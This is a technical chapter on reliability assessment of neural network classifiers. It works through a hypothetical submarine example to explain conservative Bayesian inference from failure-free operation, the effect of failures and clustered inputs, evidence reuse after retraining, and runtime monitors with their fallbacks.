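Typical errors of 0.02 are far too large for a target such as 1 failure in 10,000, and clever sampling can't reduce them enough. Suppose a network is highly confident about 99% of images and makes all its mistakes on the rest. Developers can measure the error rate on the remaining 1% with few labels, but they still have to show that the network makes almost no mistakes on the 99%. Even if they find none there, they need nearly 30,000 labels from that group to be 95% confident that it adds no more than 0.0001 to the pfd.

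## Combining earlier evidence with failure-free operation

Zhao and colleagues designed their argument to reduce the testing needed to meet a strict reliability target. It starts from prior confidence, the probability that an assessor gives to a reliability claim before seeing any operational results. Each real input that the network then handles correctly raises this probability a little.

### From doubts to prior confidence

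Suppose the submarine also carries a small network that sorts five sonar readings into "pipe" and "no pipe". Formal verification shows that its failure probability (pfd) is at most 0.0001, assuming that the verifier is sound, the labels are right and the operational profile is accurate. The assessor gives these assumptions a 2%, 5% and 3% chance of being false, respectively. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum, 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that all three are true.

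This limit holds however the doubts depend on one another. Assuming independence would raise the figure only to 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 90.3%. The bound might also hold when an assumption fails, because a few wrong labels need not invalidate it. The assessor can therefore treat 90% as a cautious value for the prior confidence, which Zhao and colleagues call $\theta$.

When doubts are added up, a long argument leaves little room for doubt about each assumption. With 20 assumptions, 99% confidence in the conclusion requires an average doubt of at most 0.05% per assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about cyber misuse in which every supporting claim has to be true, and conjectures that assessors would find it very hard to reach the necessary confidence in each claim, particularly in claims about uncertain future outcomes.

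Some of the figures can come from records. A label audit helps estimate how many labels are wrong, and verification competitions give a rough idea of how often verifiers are wrong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved after long use to be as good as their developers believed. Few such records exist for neural networks, so much of the answer has to come from expert judgement.

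Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe one way to obtain a probability from development evidence. Experts review the evidence, consider imagined successes and failures, and say how much each would surprise them. NUREG-1150, a major American study of nuclear risk, used formal procedures of this kind to estimate quantities for which there was too little data. The procedures make a judgement easier to inspect and less prone to bias, but they can't find a single correct probability. If one careful assessor says 80% and another says 95%, the safety case should give the results for both.

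### A second line of evidence

The developers might try to reduce the 10% doubt by adding a separate argument for the same bound, such as a test on labelled sonar recordings. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare it to building a system from diverse channels in the hope that one channel will work when another fails.

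Like backup channels, two arguments can fail for the same reason. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, found that a second argument, or leg, can add little when it shares assumptions with the first. If the sonar test had its own 10% doubt, independent of the doubt in the verification argument, the probability that both arguments fail would be only 1%. But the test might use the same labels and the same records of where the submarine operates. If doubts about these add up to 8%, the remaining 2% in each argument comes from the verifier in one and the test equipment in the other. The combined doubt is then still about 8%, so the second argument raises confidence from 90% to about 92%.

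Having a different team relabel the data and collecting new records from the site would help much more than running a second verifier, because these steps would reduce the shared 8%. Even a perfect second verifier would remove only 2 points.

### The worst case that fits the evidence

Bayes' rule can combine the 90% probability with operating results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible range of pfd values. The sonar assessor knows only that there is a 90% probability that the pfd is at most 0.0001. Infinitely many distributions fit this, and they lead to different conclusions.

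A common solution is to choose a convenient distribution, such as a uniform one that treats all pfd values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This adds unjustified beliefs, which can greatly affect the result when the network rarely fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free demands are needed to support a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602. The number rises to 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd and assumes the worst within each range.

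Conservative Bayesian inference always works with such partial information. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds which distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

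For the sonar network, let $X$ be the unknown pfd, with prior confidence $\theta$ that $X \le \epsilon$. After $n$ independent inputs without a failure, the assessor wants to know the probability that $X$ is at most a weaker target $p$, where $p > \epsilon$. A network with pfd $x$ handles all $n$ inputs correctly with probability $(1-x)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

$$P(X \le p \mid n \text{ successes}) \;=\; \frac{A}{A + B}$$

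where $A$ is the average of $(1-x)^n$ over the part of the prior distribution at or below $p$, weighted by its probability, and $B$ is the same for the part above $p$. The worst case makes $A$ as small as possible and $B$ as large as possible:

- The probability $\theta$ must lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. It contributes least to $A$ if it all sits at $\epsilon$, where success is least likely, so $A = \theta(1-\epsilon)^n$.
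- The remaining $1-\theta$ could lie anywhere above $\epsilon$. Any of it between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would add to $A$, so the worst case puts it all above $p$. It contributes most to $B$ just above $p$, where a bad network is most likely to pass, so $B = (1-\theta)(1-p)^n$.

The worst-case confidence is therefore

$$C \;=\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Any more detailed belief consistent with $\theta$ gives at least as much confidence as the formula does, so an assessor does not have to believe that the pfd takes one of only two values.

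### How much operation is enough

If $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, $p$ = 0.001 and $\theta$ = 0.9, then after 1,000 successes the numerator is 0.9 × 0.9048 = 0.814. The other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.3677 = 0.037, so the confidence is 0.814 / 0.851, or 95.7%.

The calculation is simpler in terms of odds. Each success multiplies the odds that the target is met by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1, so the odds have to rise elevenfold, which takes 2,663 successes.

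| Prior confidence that pfd ≤ 0.0001 | Confidence that pfd ≤ 0.001 after 1,000 successes | Successes needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 2,663 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 5,103 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7,543 |

A classical test, which doesn't use prior evidence, needs 4,603 successes for 99% confidence. Here, 99% confidence means that a network with a pfd above 0.001 would have had less than a 1% chance of passing. The Bayesian figure means that there is a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001. With that difference in mind, prior evidence reduces the amount of testing in this example only if the assessor starts with more than about 61% confidence.

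The saving also depends on the gap between $\epsilon$ and $p$. If the target were 0.0002, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 24,000 successes, slightly more than the 23,000 of the classical test. For a target below 0.0001, the worst-case confidence would be zero however long the network ran, because the prior evidence does not rule out a pfd of exactly 0.0001. The method therefore helps most when developers aim well below the required figure and have evidence that they succeeded. Proofs are unlikely to provide that evidence for an image classifier, since the verified regions cover so few of its inputs.

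The worst-case prior distribution also depends on the reliability measure. Bishop and colleagues (2011) considered the expected pfd. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one measure can be too optimistic for another, so an assessor can't reuse the same prior for every measure.

Strigini and Povyakalo asked in 2013 how likely software is to handle its next $m$ demands without a failure, given some prior probability that it is perfect. If that probability is 90%, then after 1,000 successes the worst-case chance of handling the next 1,000 demands without a failure is 97.4%. For the next 10,000 it is 92.7%, and it stays above 90% for any number of demands, because perfect software never fails. Neural networks don't have this lower limit, because few assessors could claim that one might be perfect. Even if the sonar network's pfd is exactly 0.0001, it has only a 37% chance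 of handling 10,000 inputs without a mistake. The submarine therefore has to be able to survive some mistakes, whatever the assessor believes about the pfd.

Predictions for short periods are easier to support, which is a reason to introduce a system in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Test flights before certification might total about 1,000, far too few to support a prediction about the hundreds of millions of flights that an aircraft type may make. But regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet.

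### What one failure does to the claim

The formula so far assumes no failures, but classifiers make mistakes. For a network with pfd $x$, the probability of a record with one failure and $n$ successes is proportional to $x(1-x)^n$, which is zero at $x = 0$. If the assessor can't rule out a pfd of zero, the worst case puts all the favourable probability there, and a single failure permanently reduces the confidence to zero.

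Zhao, Salako and colleagues avoid this by adding a lower limit on the pfd. For a network, an estimate of the Bayes error could justify this limit. Suppose the sonar assessor is certain that the pfd is at least 1 in a million, because some echoes from rocks look exactly like echoes from pipes. If the network fails just after its 2,663rd success, the assessor's confidence that its pfd is at most 0.001 drops from 99% to about 11%. Returning to 99% then takes about 6,650 more successes.

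The drop is so large because the least favourable assumption is now that a good network would have a pfd of 1 in a million, and such a network would almost never fail in its first few thousand inputs. Evidence that a good network's pfd can't be that low would reduce the number of additional successes needed. For example, raising the lower limit to 1 in 100,000 would cut the number from about 6,650 to about 4,400.

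The kind of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They found, perhaps surprisingly, that a worst-case analysis is less cautious when the assessor does not know which of these occurred. Suppose the record shows one missed danger, and the assessor has a lower limit only on the total failure probability. A good monitor might make only false alarms, in which case the missed danger would prove that the monitor is bad, and no amount of further success would restore confidence. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred would not notice this possibility.

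Separate lower limits for the two kinds of failure make recovery possible, though it can still be very slow. In one example, the monitor needs about ten trillion further successes, a thousand times as many as in the analysis without failure types. Developers should therefore log the type of each failure as well as the number of failures, particularly when only one kind of mistake is dangerous.

After a failure, developers often fix the cause and start counting again from zero, discarding all the earlier successes. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of demands required in the earlier example from 4,602 to 9,229. Starting again would require only 4,602 after the fix, even if the failure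 came on the first demand.

### Very low failure rates

The number of successes needed is roughly inversely proportional to the target. If both $\epsilon$ and $p$ become ten times smaller, the network has to run ten times as long.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% prior confidence, the test needs 476 million. A simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods might justify 90% prior confidence, but the driving network alone probably couldn't.

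Some requirements are far stricter. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that the most critical software often has requirements near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

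Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion hours of failure-free operation by the classical method, or 525,000 years for a single system. If the assessor is already 90% confident in a rate ten times lower, a single system still needs about 300,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 needs 30. In practice, such a claim rests almost entirely on evidence gathered before operation, because operating experience can refute the claim but adds little support for it.

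### Inputs that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly the same. At ten frames a second, a camera records 2,663 images in less than five minutes, and that video would not prove reliability. The assessor therefore has to count something closer to independent events, such as one frame per object, as Dong and colleagues did.

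Even separate encounters may be related, since a calm week can produce hundreds of easy ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with a second unknown, $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of $n$ successes becomes

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

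If $\lambda = x$, a failure doesn't affect the outcome on the next input, and the expression reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, the system either always fails or always succeeds during the test, so the probability of seeing no failures is $1-x$, however long the test lasts.

Salako and Zhao found that a small doubt about independence can greatly change the result. In their examples, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to the possibility that failures cluster. The worst-case confidence first rises with each success, almost as it would for independent inputs, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that failures alternate with successes, had no visible effect.

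A simplified calculation for the sonar network shows why. It again starts with 90% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, and divides the other 10% equally between two cases. In both, the network is unreliable, with a pfd just above 0.001, but its failures are independent in the first case and come all together in the second.

| Successes without a failure | Confidence if inputs are independent | Confidence with a 5% chance of clustering |
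|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 2,663 | 99% | 92.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 10.8% |

The confidence never reaches 93%. A long run of successes rules out an unreliable network with independent failures, but provides almost no evidence against one with clustered failures. After 50,000 inputs, even a network with a pfd of 0.0001 should have failed about five times, so a perfect record begins to suggest that the test has included only easy conditions.

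Clusters end in real use, so $\lambda = 1$ is too pessimistic as a prediction, but it is a good reason to spread a test over different seasons and sites, which supports the claim more than extending one voyage. If the record is suspiciously perfect, the assessor should also check that the log would have recorded a failure.

### Retrained networks and new surroundings

A failure-free record is evidence about one network in one setting. The submarine's image classifier has a 59% chance of handling 2,663 coastal images without a mistake, but that record would be very weak evidence of its reliability in the murkier estuary, where its pfd is about 25 times as high.

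But discarding all earlier experience after every change would be wasteful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where the assessor has some confidence, $\phi$, that the system is no worse after an update or a move to a new place. They return to the car that has driven 69 million miles, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
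|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million that the original version needed with no record at all, because the assessor has less prior confidence in the new version. Evidence for the original version supported 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than a human. That confidence carries over only if the new version is no worse, and the 20% doubt about this adds to the original 10%, leaving 70%. The developers can avoid this loss by repeating the verification and testing on the new version to give it its own prior confidence.

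A longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. After a very large number of miles without a death, the least favourable explanation is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also give the new setting its own prior confidence. They consider a car that has driven through winter and will now drive through summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident in a failure probability of at most 0.0001 in each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse. If the target is 0.001, driving 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaces about 120 summer ones. This is a modest reduction, even though the car hasn't changed and the new conditions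 are easier. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for later work, and a retrained network could be worse in ways that weather statistics don't reveal.

### Monitoring the network in use

Operating results accumulate slowly, and meanwhile the network may receive inputs unlike any it has handled. A runtime monitor checks each input or decision as it occurs and can transfer control to a safer fallback. Some monitors track the surroundings. The valet-parking system in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* measures light, rain, fog and speed while the car drives, and uses them to update the estimated confidence in the object detector.

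It also uses simulations to learn the safe limits of these conditions. The published example shows why people need to check them. One rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the safe range, while another, for the same light, fog and sun, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. The two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h on a dry day.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the network itself, and they want developers to certify the two together. The monitor works in three steps:

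1. Developers run the network on many inputs with known answers and record the features it computes for each one.
2. A program groups similar records and encloses each group in a box. Positive boxes contain correct decisions and negative boxes contain mistakes.
3. In use, the monitor accepts a decision whose features fall in a positive box and rejects one that falls in a negative box. If the features fall in no box, the input is unfamiliar, and a cautious monitor rejects that too.

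The proposed guarantee has two levels. The first uses the known examples inside each box to bound the probability of a wrong decision there. The second uses further examples to bound the probability that a future input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

This requires many labelled inputs. Suppose a monitor has 100 positive boxes, and developers test each with 3,000 new labelled inputs, or 300,000 in total, and find no mistakes. To be 95% confident in all 100 limits at once, they need 99.95% confidence in each, which gives a limit of about 0.0025 per box. The inputs have to be new because the developers drew the positive boxes around correct decisions, so the original examples could not show any mistakes.

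It takes less effort to test the network and monitor as a single system and count a failure only when the monitor accepts a wrong answer. About 30,000 random inputs without such a failure would limit its probability to 0.0001 with 95% confidence. The conservative Bayesian formula also applies to the combined system, and the monitor may justify higher prior confidence. The box-by-box figures are more useful for finding where the network is weak.

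### Fewer failures and more rejections

A monitor's value depends on how many failures it prevents per input it rejects, which varies with the operational profile. The submarine's image classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 clear images and 1 in 100 murky ones. The table compares an ideal monitor for this classifier, which rejects every murky image and no clear ones, with a more realistic one that rejects 90% of murky images and 5% of clear ones. All the figures are invented.

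| Place | Monitor | Images rejected | Images accepted and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast (1% murky) | None | 0% | 0.0002 |
| Coast | Ideal | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Coast | Realistic | 5.9% | 0.0001 |
| Estuary (50% murky) | None | 0% | 0.005 |
| Estuary | Ideal | 50% | 0.00005 |
| Estuary | Realistic | 47.5% | 0.00055 |

Off the coast, each monitor halves the failures, but the realistic one rejects nearly six times as many images as the ideal one. In the estuary, both reject about half the images, but the ideal monitor cuts failures a hundredfold and the realistic one only ninefold. The 10% of murky images that the realistic monitor accepts cause most of the remaining failures.

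Rejecting images also creates risk, because each rejection makes the submarine rely on a fallback, such as backing away or asking a human operator. If that fallback fails once in 1,000 rejections, the ideal monitor in the estuary adds 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 to the failure probability of the whole vehicle, ten times the classifier's remaining 0.00005. A tighter monitor would then make the submarine less safe. Developers therefore have to consider the fallback's reliability when they set the monitor's threshold.

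Developers can count rejections easily, but telling which were necessary is harder. For a classifier, people can label the rejected images afterwards. If a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how analysts reconstruct the missing outcome from the recorded data, often by simulating how other road users would have reacted. The result depends on the simulation, so the measured rate of false alarms is uncertain.

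The rejection rate is useful even without labels. If the ideal monitor normally rejects 1% of images and then starts rejecting 50%, the submarine has probably moved into water that its operating record doesn't cover. The assessor should then stop adding new successes to the old total until there is evidence that the two settings are comparable.
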